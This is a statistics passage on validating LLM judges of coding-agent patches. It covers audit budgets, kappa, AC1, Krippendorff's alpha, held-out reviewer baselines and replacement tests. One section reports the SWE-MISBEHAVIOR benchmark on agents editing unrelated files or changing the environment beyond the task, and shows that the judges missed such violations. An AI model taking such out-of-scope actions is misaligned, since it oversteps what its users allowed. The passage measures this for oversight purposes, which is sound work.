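A team needs a larger version of that check, because more verdicts from the same judge can't reveal its bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a Bradley-Terry model in which an attempt's apparent score is its quality $\theta$ plus a bonus $b$ for some feature $x$, such as length:

$$\theta+b\,x=(\theta+\delta x)+(b-\delta)\,x$$

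The two sides are equal for any $\delta$, so the judge's verdicts fit "long patches are better" and "the judge is biased toward long patches" equally well, however many pairs it compares. Human labels can separate the two explanations. In one set of experiments, as few as 10 trusted labels were enough for a useful test of whether correcting for a suspected bias would help.

The audit should draw pairs at random from those the team didn't escalate, and reviewers shouldn't be able to tell them apart from escalated pairs. The overturn rate on escalated pairs can't replace the audit. If a new version of the agent starts to produce convincing but wrong patches, the judge may label those pairs confidently, in which case they won't be escalated and the overturn rate won't reflect the errors.

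*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to split a labelling budget between true labels and preference judgments when the goal is to estimate a quantity. The team here wants to correct labels as well as estimate how many are wrong, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose the team can do 2,000 reviews, and a senior developer also rechecks every overturned label and removes the false overturns. The table assumes that the 85% catch rate is known and that the 2,000 suspicious pairs are all equally likely to be wrong.

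| Pairs in the random audit | Escalated pairs | Error rate left | 95% margin | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 5.9% | unknown | unknown |
| 100 | 1,900 | 6.1% | ±4.2 points | 10.3% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 6.9% | ±2.3 points | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.1% | ±1.7 points | 9.8% |

Spending the whole budget on escalation leaves the fewest wrong labels, but then the team couldn't show that it had met its 10% target. Of these options, an audit of 400 pairs, a fifth of the budget, gives the lowest upper end for the estimated share of wrong labels. The recheck adds nearly 600 short reviews. For a new agent or a new kind of task, splitting the budget evenly between escalation and auditing is safer at first, because the team doesn't yet know whether its signals find the wrong labels.

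The team should expect the 400-pair audit to overturn about 25 labels, counting only the reversals that the recheck confirms. If the count is 50, nearly 15% of the labels on unescalated pairs are probably wrong, and the team should stop using the batch until it has found the cause and set its thresholds again.

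## Calculating agreement between reviewer and evaluator

Reviewers in the running example overturn 14.6% of the labels they check, so their *raw agreement* with the evaluator is about 85%. Two raters who chose between A and B by coin toss would agree half the time, so agreement coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance. The common coefficients give almost the same result for blind choices between two attempts in random order. For other kinds of verdict, the same data can look nearly perfect by one coefficient and worthless by another.

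### Cohen's kappa on 200 pairs

Suppose reviewers blindly judge 200 pairs from the random audit, with the attempts in random order as A and B. (All figures for the running example are illustrative, here and below.)

| | Reviewer chose A | Reviewer chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator chose A | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Evaluator chose B | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 170 pairs, so the raw agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. *Cohen's kappa* takes the chance agreement $p_e$ from each rater's own totals. Both chose A half the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A on a quarter of the pairs and both choose B on another quarter, which makes $p_e$ 0.50. Kappa is then

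$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.70$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

With two choices, $p_e$ is 0.50 whenever at least one rater picks A half the time, even if the other strongly favours one position. Kappa is then $2p_o-1$, so it gives no information beyond the observed agreement of 85%.

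### The same data coded as "upheld" or "overturned"

A review database may store only whether the reviewer upheld or overturned the evaluator's label. If the team calculates kappa from that column, it has to count every label as a vote by the evaluator for "upheld".

| | Reviewer upheld | Reviewer overturned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator "upheld" | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Evaluator "overturned" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

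No verdict has changed and raw agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement is now $1\times0.85+0\times0.15=0.85$, so kappa is 0. When one rater always gives the same answer, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are always equal, so kappa would be 0 whether reviewers overturned 1% or 60% of the labels.

The usual format for DPO data makes the same mistake easy, because it stores the labelled winner first, so the evaluator always appears to choose the first attempt. A similar problem occurred in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked the output of a pipeline that analyses social media comments. Kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the same verdict.

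The team must calculate kappa on the blind A/B choices, so it should store the order in which each reviewer saw the attempts. If it has lost the order, it can assign A and B at random afterwards, which brings kappa back to about 0.70.

### More reviewers, missing ratings and graded preferences

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. The table lists the alternatives and how each handles chance.

| Data | Coefficient | Source of the chance term |
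|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one winner per pair | Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own totals |
| Two raters, graded preferences | Weighted kappa | Each rater's own totals, with larger gaps counting more |
| The same number of ratings on every pair, not necessarily from the same people | Fleiss's kappa | All ratings pooled |
| Different numbers of ratings per pair | Krippendorff's alpha | All ratings pooled |
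| Two or more raters, very uneven verdicts | Gwet's AC1 (disputed) | An estimate of how often raters guess |

*Fleiss's kappa* has the same form as Cohen's, but $p_o$ is the average share of agreeing reviewer pairs. If $r$ reviewers judge a pair and $r_A$ of them choose A and $r_B$ choose B, that share is

$$\frac{r_A(r_A-1)+r_B(r_B-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

With three reviewers, a unanimous verdict scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. If reviewers are unanimous on 150 of 200 pairs and split on the other 50, the mean score, $p_o$, is 0.83. The chance term, which is the sum of the squared shares of A and B verdicts, is 0.50 here, so Fleiss's kappa is 0.67.

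*Krippendorff's alpha* works with disagreement, so it can use a pair with two ratings alongside a pair with five:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_o=\frac1n\sum_u m_u d_u$$

Here $m_u$ is the number of ratings on preference pair $u$, $d_u$ is the share of rater pairs that disagree on it, and $n$ is the total number of ratings. $D_e$ is the share of disagreements among all possible pairs of ratings in the whole pool. The calculation leaves out preference pairs with only one rating. On the 200 preference pairs above, alpha is also 0.70. Alpha can also handle graded ratings by using the distance between two ratings instead of whether they disagree.

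*Weighted kappa* is for raters who also say how strongly they prefer an attempt. It gives each combination of grades $i$ and $j$ a penalty $w_{ij}$, either the distance $|i-j|$ (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights):

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,p_{i\cdot}\,p_{\cdot j}}$$

In this formula $p_{ij}$ is the share of pairs with grades $i$ and $j$, and $p_{i\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot j}$ are the raters' overall shares.

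Weighted kappa suits quality scores better than preference pairs. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) compared a model judge's scores with human scores for 100 code review comments. For clarity scores from 1 to 10, kappa was 0.64 without weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights, because most disagreements were small. The difference between a 7 and an 8 matters little on that scale. But if preference pairs are graded "strongly A", "slightly A", "slightly B" or "strongly B", those weights penalize a disagreement between "slightly A" and "slightly B" no more than one between "slightly A" and "strongly A", though only the first reverses the training label.

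The next table shows what happens if both raters use each grade for a quarter of the 200 pairs and all 30 disagreements are between "slightly A" and "slightly B".

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Kappa on the winner only | 0.70 |
| Kappa on four grades, no weights | 0.80 |
| Kappa on four grades, linear weights | 0.88 |
| Kappa on four grades, quadratic weights | 0.94 |

Every row includes the same 30 reversed labels. A team should therefore report kappa on the winner first and measure agreement on strength separately.

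### When nearly every patch is acceptable

Random order keeps A and B verdicts balanced, but nothing balances accept and reject verdicts on single patches. Suppose a reviewer and a model each judge the same 100 patches. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and they disagree on 8, with each rejecting 4 that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 92%. Each accepts 94 patches, so chance agreement is $0.94^2+0.06^2=0.887$, and kappa is only 0.29. If the 92 agreements had been split evenly between acceptances and rejections, kappa would have been 0.84.

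Statisticians call this the *prevalence effect* or the kappa paradox. Calculating agreement separately for each verdict helps explain it. When one rater accepts a patch, the other also accepts it 96% of the time, but when one rejects a patch, the other rejects it only 33% of the time. The raters have shown little consistency about rejections, which are the verdicts a team most needs to trust.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Their benchmark counts actions that go beyond the task, such as editing unrelated files, and model judges do part of the counting. To validate the judges, the researchers had three annotators label 200 agent runs and compared each judge with the annotators' majority label. The results below cover two of the four behaviours, failing to read the right files and making unnecessary changes to the system environment.

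| Judge | File reading, raw | File reading, kappa | Environment, raw | Environment, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 74.0% | −0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the scores below zero largely to the prevalence effect, since violations of the environment rule were rare. That explains the low kappa, but it doesn't make the 98% agreement good evidence. If all the figures pool the 200 runs, the environment columns fit only one set of counts, in which the annotators found a violation in one run and no judge flagged it. Gemini flagged 14 other runs, Claude 3 and DeepSeek 51. On those counts, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time.

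So the sample can't show whether any of the judges detects such violations, yet the benchmark relies on Gemini 3 Flash to count them. In one setting, Gemini 3 Flash flags them in 53% of runs.

The prevalence effect doesn't explain Claude's 0.08 on file reading either, because all three judges were compared with the same human labels and Gemini reached 0.85. Those figures imply that a judge that always gave the more common answer would have agreed with the annotators on roughly 86% of runs, about as often as Claude did.

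### Does AC1 repair the problem or hide it?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different chance term. Gwet assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of their verdicts. If $\pi$ is the average share of acceptances, the estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is highest when the verdicts split evenly. The result is

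$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_o-2\pi(1-\pi)}{1-2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the 100 patches, the chance term is $2\times0.94\times0.06=0.113$, and AC1 is 0.91 where kappa is 0.29.

Researchers disagree about which measure of agreement to trust. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa because one category dominates its data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also omits kappa, reporting raw agreement ($p_o$), AC1 and PABAK, which equals $2p_o-1$ for two categories.

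Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the *disagreement* expected between two unrelated raters with the same acceptance rate. AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each give the rare verdict to 10% of items and never to the same item. This is the lowest agreement those totals allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. By the counts inferred above, AC1 for Claude on the environment rule would be 0.98, though Claude missed the only violation and flagged three runs that had none.

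Gwet is right that kappa can fall even when raters are no less skilled. Two raters who each judge 90% of good patches and 90% of bad patches correctly, and who make independent mistakes, agree on 82% of patches, whatever share are bad. If half the patches are bad, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. If only 5% are bad, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76, so neither is a stable measure of skill. However, the low kappa is a reasonable sign that the rejections are unreliable. When 5% of patches are bad, only about a third of those each rater rejects are really bad, because the rater's mistakes on the many good patches outnumber the bad patches caught.

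For a team that wants to find bad patches, AC1 mostly hides the problem. It also does not correct the coding mistake, since AC1 is 0.83 on the "upheld" or "overturned" data, higher than the 0.70 for the blind choices. Collecting more of the rare cases is a better remedy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a stream in which 2% of items are clear defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests drawing a fixed number from each class, such as 40 defects. Any overall figure then needs the same reweighting as the strata in the audit.

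### Ties, discarded pairs and inconsistent verdicts

Suppose there were originally 250 pairs, and 50 were excluded to leave the 200. On 20 of the 50 excluded pairs, the evaluator picked a winner but the reviewer called a tie. On another 20, the reviewer picked a winner but the evaluator had no winner because its verdict changed when the pair's order was swapped. On the remaining 10, neither picked a winner.

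| Treatment | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only pairs with a winner from both | 200 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Keep every pair the evaluator labelled, and count the reviewer's ties as disagreements | 220 | 77% | 0.58 |
| Treat "no winner" as a third verdict | 250 | 72% | 0.53 |
| The same, with half credit when only one of them names a winner | 250 | 80% | 0.59 |

The 220 pairs best represent the training data, because pairs without a proposed winner never become labels. A team that doesn't count ties as label errors can use the 200 pairs instead, but it should report how many pairs it dropped, because that number can depend on the judge's prompt. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* uses increasingly forceful prompts to make a judge ignore presentation, partly to see how much more often the judge abstains as a result.

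Running the judge only once per pair would hide the fact that its choice depended on the order for 20 pairs. Those pairs, on which only the reviewer named a winner, would then have a winner from both. If the two agreed on half of them, raw agreement would be 82% and kappa 0.64 over 220 pairs.

Pairs that the labelling standard excludes don't belong in any of these rows, and the team has to remove them before comparing the verdicts. If the team instead looks at the 30 disagreements and discards 10 as "vague", raw agreement rises from 85% to 89% and kappa from 0.70 to 0.79.

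### Intervals that respect issues

Because wrong labels cluster by issue, an interval for kappa should treat the issue as the unit. A bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw issues at random with replacement, as many as the sample contains. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each issue drawn, keep all its pairs and all the ratings on them.
3. Calculate kappa.
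4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If the 200 pairs come from 200 issues, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. If they come from 20 issues with 10 pairs each, and the correlation within an issue is 0.2 as before, the interval widens to roughly 0.53 to 0.87.

Kappa is much less certain when one verdict is rare. For the 100 single-patch verdicts, its interval runs from just below zero to about 0.6, because the estimate depends heavily on two patches that both the reviewer and the evaluator rejected. If both had accepted one of those patches instead, kappa would be 0.16 rather than 0.29.

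These intervals describe only the reviewers who took part. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the raters are also a sample, and that earlier formulas ignored this. A team with only three or four reviewers can at least recalculate kappa leaving out one reviewer at a time. If leaving out one person changes kappa a lot, the result may not hold for new reviewers.

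### What "substantial agreement" means

Many papers use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 to describe kappa in words: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guideline. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and adds that the minimum in many texts is 0.80.

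Authors also apply labels such as "substantial" and "almost perfect" loosely. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated code review, describes kappas from 0.71 to 0.87 as almost perfect agreement, though the lower values are only "substantial" on the usual scale. The label can also change with the coefficient. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater matched a senior colleague on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Kappa was 0.63, or "substantial", while AC1 was 0.89, which would be "almost perfect" on a scale designed for kappa.

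Sampling error can exceed the width of a band. According to *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?*, Gwet recommends using the highest band that the true value reaches with 95% confidence. By that rule, the kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" if the pairs come from 200 issues but only "moderate" if they come from 20.

Even a precise kappa doesn't show that labels are fit for training. If reviewers made no mistakes, "substantial" agreement on blind A/B choices would correspond to label error rates from 10% to almost 20%. The team in the running example accepts up to 10%, so labels with "substantial" agreement could have almost twice as many errors as the team allows.

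An overall kappa can also hide a bias. The judge in the earlier example, which favours longer patches, would have an overall kappa of 0.76 against perfect reviewers, but −0.60 on the 1,500 pairs where its bias matters.

### Agreement is not accuracy

If two raters choose the right winner with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

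$$p_o=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

If their mistakes were independent, an evaluator that is right 88% of the time and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would agree on only 80.4% of pairs. When mistakes are independent, agreement is always lower than either one's accuracy, as long as both do better than guessing and neither is perfect.

Agreement is higher when the reviewer and the evaluator make mistakes on the same pairs. If the reviewer's mistakes all fall on pairs that the evaluator also gets wrong, the two agree on 98% of pairs. If they never make a mistake on the same pair, they agree on 78%. Agreement can therefore vary by 20 points while both accuracies stay the same.

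Measuring agreement with the evaluator makes a poor review look better than a careful one. The blind reviewers in the running example catch 85% of wrong labels and overturn 5% of right ones, so 94% of their verdicts are correct. They agree with the evaluator on 85% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.71. In the earlier example, reviewers who see the evaluator's choice first catch 40% of wrong labels and overturn 1% of right ones. Only 92% of their verdicts are correct, but they agree with the evaluator on 94% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.89.

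The agreement rate sets an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. When two raters choose different winners, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed 92.5%, and it could be far lower.

### The minimum to report

The following table gives enough detail for someone else to recalculate the coefficients and see what they leave out.

| Item | In the running example |
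|---|---|
| How the team chose the pairs | Random audit, one pair from each of 200 issues, after exclusions |
| What the raters saw | Attempts in random order, with the evaluator's choice hidden |
| Reviewers | Number of reviewers, and how many judged each pair |
| Full table of counts | 85 both A, 85 both B, 15 and 15 disagreements |
| Ties and inconsistent verdicts | 50 of 250 pairs lacked a winner from one or both; left out of the main figure |
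| Other discarded pairs | Number and reasons, decided before comparing verdicts |
| Raw agreement | 85% |
| Named coefficient with its interval | Cohen's kappa 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80), bootstrap by issue |
| Result for each type of pair | Pass-fail: 108 of 120, kappa 0.80; same-outcome: 62 of 80, kappa 0.55 |
| Single-patch verdicts, if any | Agreement on acceptances 96%, on rejections 33% |
| Reviewers' accuracy on planted pairs | Catch 85% of wrong labels, overturn 5% of right ones |

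## Judging the evaluator against what human reviewers achieve

The evaluator in the running example agrees with a reviewer on about 85% of pairs. Whether that is good depends on how often a second reviewer would agree with the first. The evaluator is clearly worse than a person if two careful reviewers agree on 95% of pairs, but it may be as good as another reviewer if they agree on 80%. A team therefore needs a human baseline, though the usual one unfairly favors the evaluator.

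### Three reviewers on the same 200 pairs

Suppose three reviewers blindly judge another 200 pairs, choosing A or B each time. (All figures in the running example are illustrative.) They are unanimous on 140 pairs and split two to one on the other 60. The evaluator matches the majority on 126 of the unanimous pairs and 39 of the split ones.

That is 165 of 200 pairs, or 82.5%. Two reviewers agree with each other only 80% of the time, because when three reviewers split on a pair, only one of the three possible pairings of reviewers agrees. The evaluator therefore appears to outperform the humans.

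But a majority vote is easier to match than one person's verdict, because it cancels some individual mistakes. The evaluator agrees with all three reviewers on 126 pairs, with two of them on 39 and with one of them on 21. It agrees with an individual reviewer 79.5% of the time on average, slightly less than the reviewers agree with one another (80%).

The *held-out reviewer baseline* makes the comparison fair in a different way. The team leaves out one reviewer, measures how well that person matches the remaining reviewers, and then measures the evaluator against the same reviewers. It repeats this for each reviewer. When only two reviewers remain, they have a majority only if they agree, so the last row of the table excludes cases where they disagree.

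| Target | Evaluator | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all three reviewers | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Each other reviewer separately | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| The two remaining reviewers, when they agree | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The 90% in the top row is too high because each reviewer's own vote counts towards the majority. In the other rows, the evaluator is about half a point behind the reviewers. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so the team can't tell which is better.

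### What pooled ratings hide in software engineering

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this kind of baseline to three published benchmarks for model judges. All three use ratings of single items instead of preference pairs:

- **Code summaries:** three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of Java or Python code from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
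- **Commit messages:** six people rated 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well they explained what had changed and why.
- **Readability:** nine computer science students rated 124 Java snippets from 1 to 5.

For each benchmark, He and colleagues compared the median human rating with the scores of the judge that had done best in the original study. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the nine comparisons.

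| Criterion | Judge and median rating | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On the last two criteria, the judge seems to beat human reviewers when the baseline is their agreement with one another. It falls behind when the baseline is a held-out reviewer scored against the same kind of target as the judge, although the gap on readability isn't statistically significant. The judges scored below the held-out baseline in all nine comparisons.

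He and colleagues then sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. A summary had high consensus if all three ratings matched, partial if two matched and low if all differed. They sorted commit messages by the gap between the highest and lowest rating, and readability items by the share of raters who gave the median score. Low-consensus items made up only 3% to 12% of the summaries, but 45% to 50% of the commit messages. The overall alpha of 0.69 for "why" combines perfect agreement on a fifth of the messages with an alpha of 0.40 on half of them.

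On unanimous items, the judges did clearly worse than people. For content adequacy in Java, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.63, where human agreement is 1 by definition. This slightly overstates human agreement, because the held-out person's own rating helped make the item unanimous. When only the other five raters' ratings defined the groups for commit messages, human agreement in the high-consensus group fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

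### Why judges look better on contested items

The result reversed on contested items. GPT-4-turbo's alpha on the contested Java summaries was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for a held-out rater, an apparent lead of 0.43.

The 60 split pairs in the running example show how this can happen. Reviewers agree with one another on only a third of those comparisons, because the team chose pairs on which reviewers had disagreed. A coin toss would match an individual reviewer half the time, so it would seem to outperform people on these pairs.

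To test for this effect, He and colleagues held out one human rater to act as the judge and called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed. The held-out rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. GPT-4-turbo's original lead is therefore no evidence that it judges difficult summaries better than a person does.

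The choice of baseline explained most of GPT-4's lead over human raters on contested commit messages. On "why", GPT-4 was 0.24 ahead when the baseline was the raters' agreement with one another, but only 0.06 ahead when it was a held-out rater, and that smaller lead wasn't significant. When three raters chose the contested messages and the other three supplied the baseline, the lead shrank to 0.03.

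Newer models didn't change the overall result. He et al. tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as well as two methods that combine several judgments, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, both running on GPT-5.4-mini. None of the five beat the original judge's agreement with the median rating in more than four of the nine comparisons. The combined methods did best on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against a human baseline of 0.40. The newer models used the original studies' prompts and might do better with prompts written for them.

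The held-out baseline applies directly to preference pairs, but the groups need more reviewers. If two reviewers disagree about A and B, any third verdict matches exactly one of them, whether it comes from an expert, a model or a coin flip. With three reviewers, a team therefore can't tell who judges contested pairs better. A team could have six people each judge 60 pairs, use three people's verdicts to sort the pairs into unanimous and split, and compare the evaluator with the other three. That takes 360 reviews, so it makes sense only if the team wants the evaluator to decide contested pairs by itself.

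### Human-Ceiling Agreement

*Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), proposed by He and colleagues, is a single score for comparing many judges. It is 0 for a judge that scores at random, ignoring the item but using each score as often as people do, and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another.

For item $i$, let $C_i$ be the average distance between two human ratings, $D_i$ the average distance between the judge and a human, and $D_i^{\text{rnd}}$ the same distance for the random scorer. Then

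$$w_i=\max(0,\;D_i^{\text{rnd}}-C_i),\qquad \text{HCA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{rnd}}-D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{rnd}}-C_i)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is large when people agree much more closely than they would by chance and zero when they don't. He and colleagues give an example with three items, in which people use the scores 1 to 5 equally often overall.

| Human ratings | $C_i$ | $D_i^{\text{rnd}}$ | Weight | Judge's score | $D_i$ |
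|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not used |

The numerator is $2\times1+0.67\times1=2.67$ and the denominator is $2\times2+0.67\times0.67=4.44$, so HCA is 0.60. This places the judge 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

On "why", low-consensus messages are half the benchmark but carry only 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scores 0.87 there and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.76. On readability, several judges score above 1, but He and colleagues don't treat those scores as better than human. People agree so little on readability that the random and human reference points are close together.

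For preference pairs, the distance is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they don't, so a random choice is on average 0.5 from each reviewer's verdict. A unanimous pair then has a weight of 0.5, and a two-to-one split has a weight of 0. In the running example, HCA therefore depends only on the 140 unanimous pairs and comes to 0.80. With five reviewers, a four-to-one split would have a fifth of the weight of a unanimous pair. HCA is useful for ranking evaluators on clear cases, but with three reviewers it doesn't measure how evaluators do on the 60 pairs where the reviewers disagree.

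### How filtering raises published agreement

Published agreement figures for human labels can also make a poor baseline, because many dataset builders remove disagreement before calculating them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate chat answers for *HelpSteer2*. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality assurance, and to 0.791 after the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings were too far apart.

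Some of that gain probably reflects better labels. The project clarified its guidelines, and people checked each annotation at least twice. But the project also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings when up to five people had rated an answer. In total, it excluded about half of all annotations.

Keeping only the three closest ratings raises agreement even when the ratings contain no information. If five reviewers choose A or B by coin toss, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping those three always gives 100% agreement.

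HelpSteer2 left out prompts containing code because its annotators weren't programmers. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), included 8,857 coding pairs judged by people with software engineering experience. Three to five people graded each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The project again kept the three closest grades. It dropped pairs on which those grades differed by more than 2, and pairs for which anyone said neither answer was valid.

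Weighted kappa for the remaining coding pairs was 0.897. Given the spread of the final preferences, the filter's limit of 2 alone would have kept kappa above roughly 0.6, even if the ratings for every remaining pair had differed by 2. The filter can also keep pairs whose reviewers disagreed about the winner, because −1 and 1 differ by exactly 2. The project published the pairs whose ratings averaged zero but didn't use them to train reward models.

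An evaluator has to judge the pairs that people found confusing as well as the clear ones, so comparing it with the filtered agreement of 0.897 would make it look worse than it is. The fair baseline is agreement among all qualified reviewers on their first blind verdicts, before outliers or disputed pairs are removed. Filtering may still be worthwhile for the training data.

### Experts disagree about style

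Running the code rarely settles a disagreement about style. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions to measure how much experts' tastes differ (*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*). The solutions in each pair differ mainly in commenting, modularity (how much the code is split into functions), computational complexity or readability.

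Seventy-three experts, all with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering, were recruited to grade pairs of solutions. Each had to pass a test on telling such solutions apart. Three experts graded each pair. They saw an explanation of how the two solutions differed and graded which one they would choose in their daily work, from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

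Mokhova and colleagues report the average difference between two experts' grades rather than kappa or alpha, because they didn't expect the experts to share one right answer.

| Difference between the solutions | Average difference between two experts |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

Two people who chose grades uniformly at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts' grades weren't spread quite that evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one expert's preference about comments does little to predict another's. Experts disagreed even about complexity, for example because some considered the worst case and others the average case.

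The same study shows how comparing a model with the experts' mean grade can make it seem closer to them than they are to one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grade was on average 1.49 from the mean of the three experts' grades, while two experts' grades were on average 1.74 apart. But it is easier to be close to a mean than to individual grades. On one pair about comments, the experts chose 5, 1 and 1, which differ by 2.67 on average. Qwen3-Coder chose 2, a grade no expert gave, and was only 0.33 from their mean.

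These solutions are short programs, and the experts had no project conventions to follow. In a real project, a style guide might settle how many comments to write. If it doesn't, the labelling standard should either include a rule or have reviewers record a tie when two patches differ only in the number of comments. Other people often failed to predict the developers' choices in TRACE, which also suggests that some preferences depend on the person.

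### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the held-out comparison into a yes-or-no decision. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For preference pairs, the test works like this:

1. Leave out one reviewer.
2. On each pair, count how many of the other reviewers agree with the evaluator and how many agree with the person left out. The one with more agreement wins, and a draw counts for both.
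3. Calculate the share of pairs on which the evaluator did at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the evaluator.
4. Test whether the evaluator's share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat for every reviewer and correct for the number of tests. The evaluator passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

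The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. On MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference pairs, three experts compared chatbot conversations, and none of the six models passed. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old.

If each reviewer in the running example is in the minority on 20 of the 60 split pairs, the evaluator does at least as well as a given reviewer on 93% of pairs, and the reviewer does at least as well as the evaluator on 93.5%. The evaluator would then pass with an allowance of 0.2 or 0.1 but fail with 0.05.

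The allowance for experts, 0.2, is very generous for training labels. On these 200 pairs, an evaluator could contradict the reviewers on 37 of the 140 unanimous pairs, choose at random on the split ones and still pass. A team that can accept at most 10% wrong labels should choose a much smaller allowance, and it still needs the random audit to estimate the error rate.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is hard to arrange when reviewers know different projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the mixed group's disagreement is at most 10% higher than the all-human group's.

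Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Using the best of up to five prompting methods raised this to 95. On an image dataset with known answers, 9 setups were at least as accurate as a person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups passed.

About 100 items were often enough, but questions with only two answers need more. The evaluator in the running example would probably fail with 200 pairs because its estimated shortfall, though well inside the allowed margin, is too uncertain. It would need about 600 pairs for an even chance of passing.

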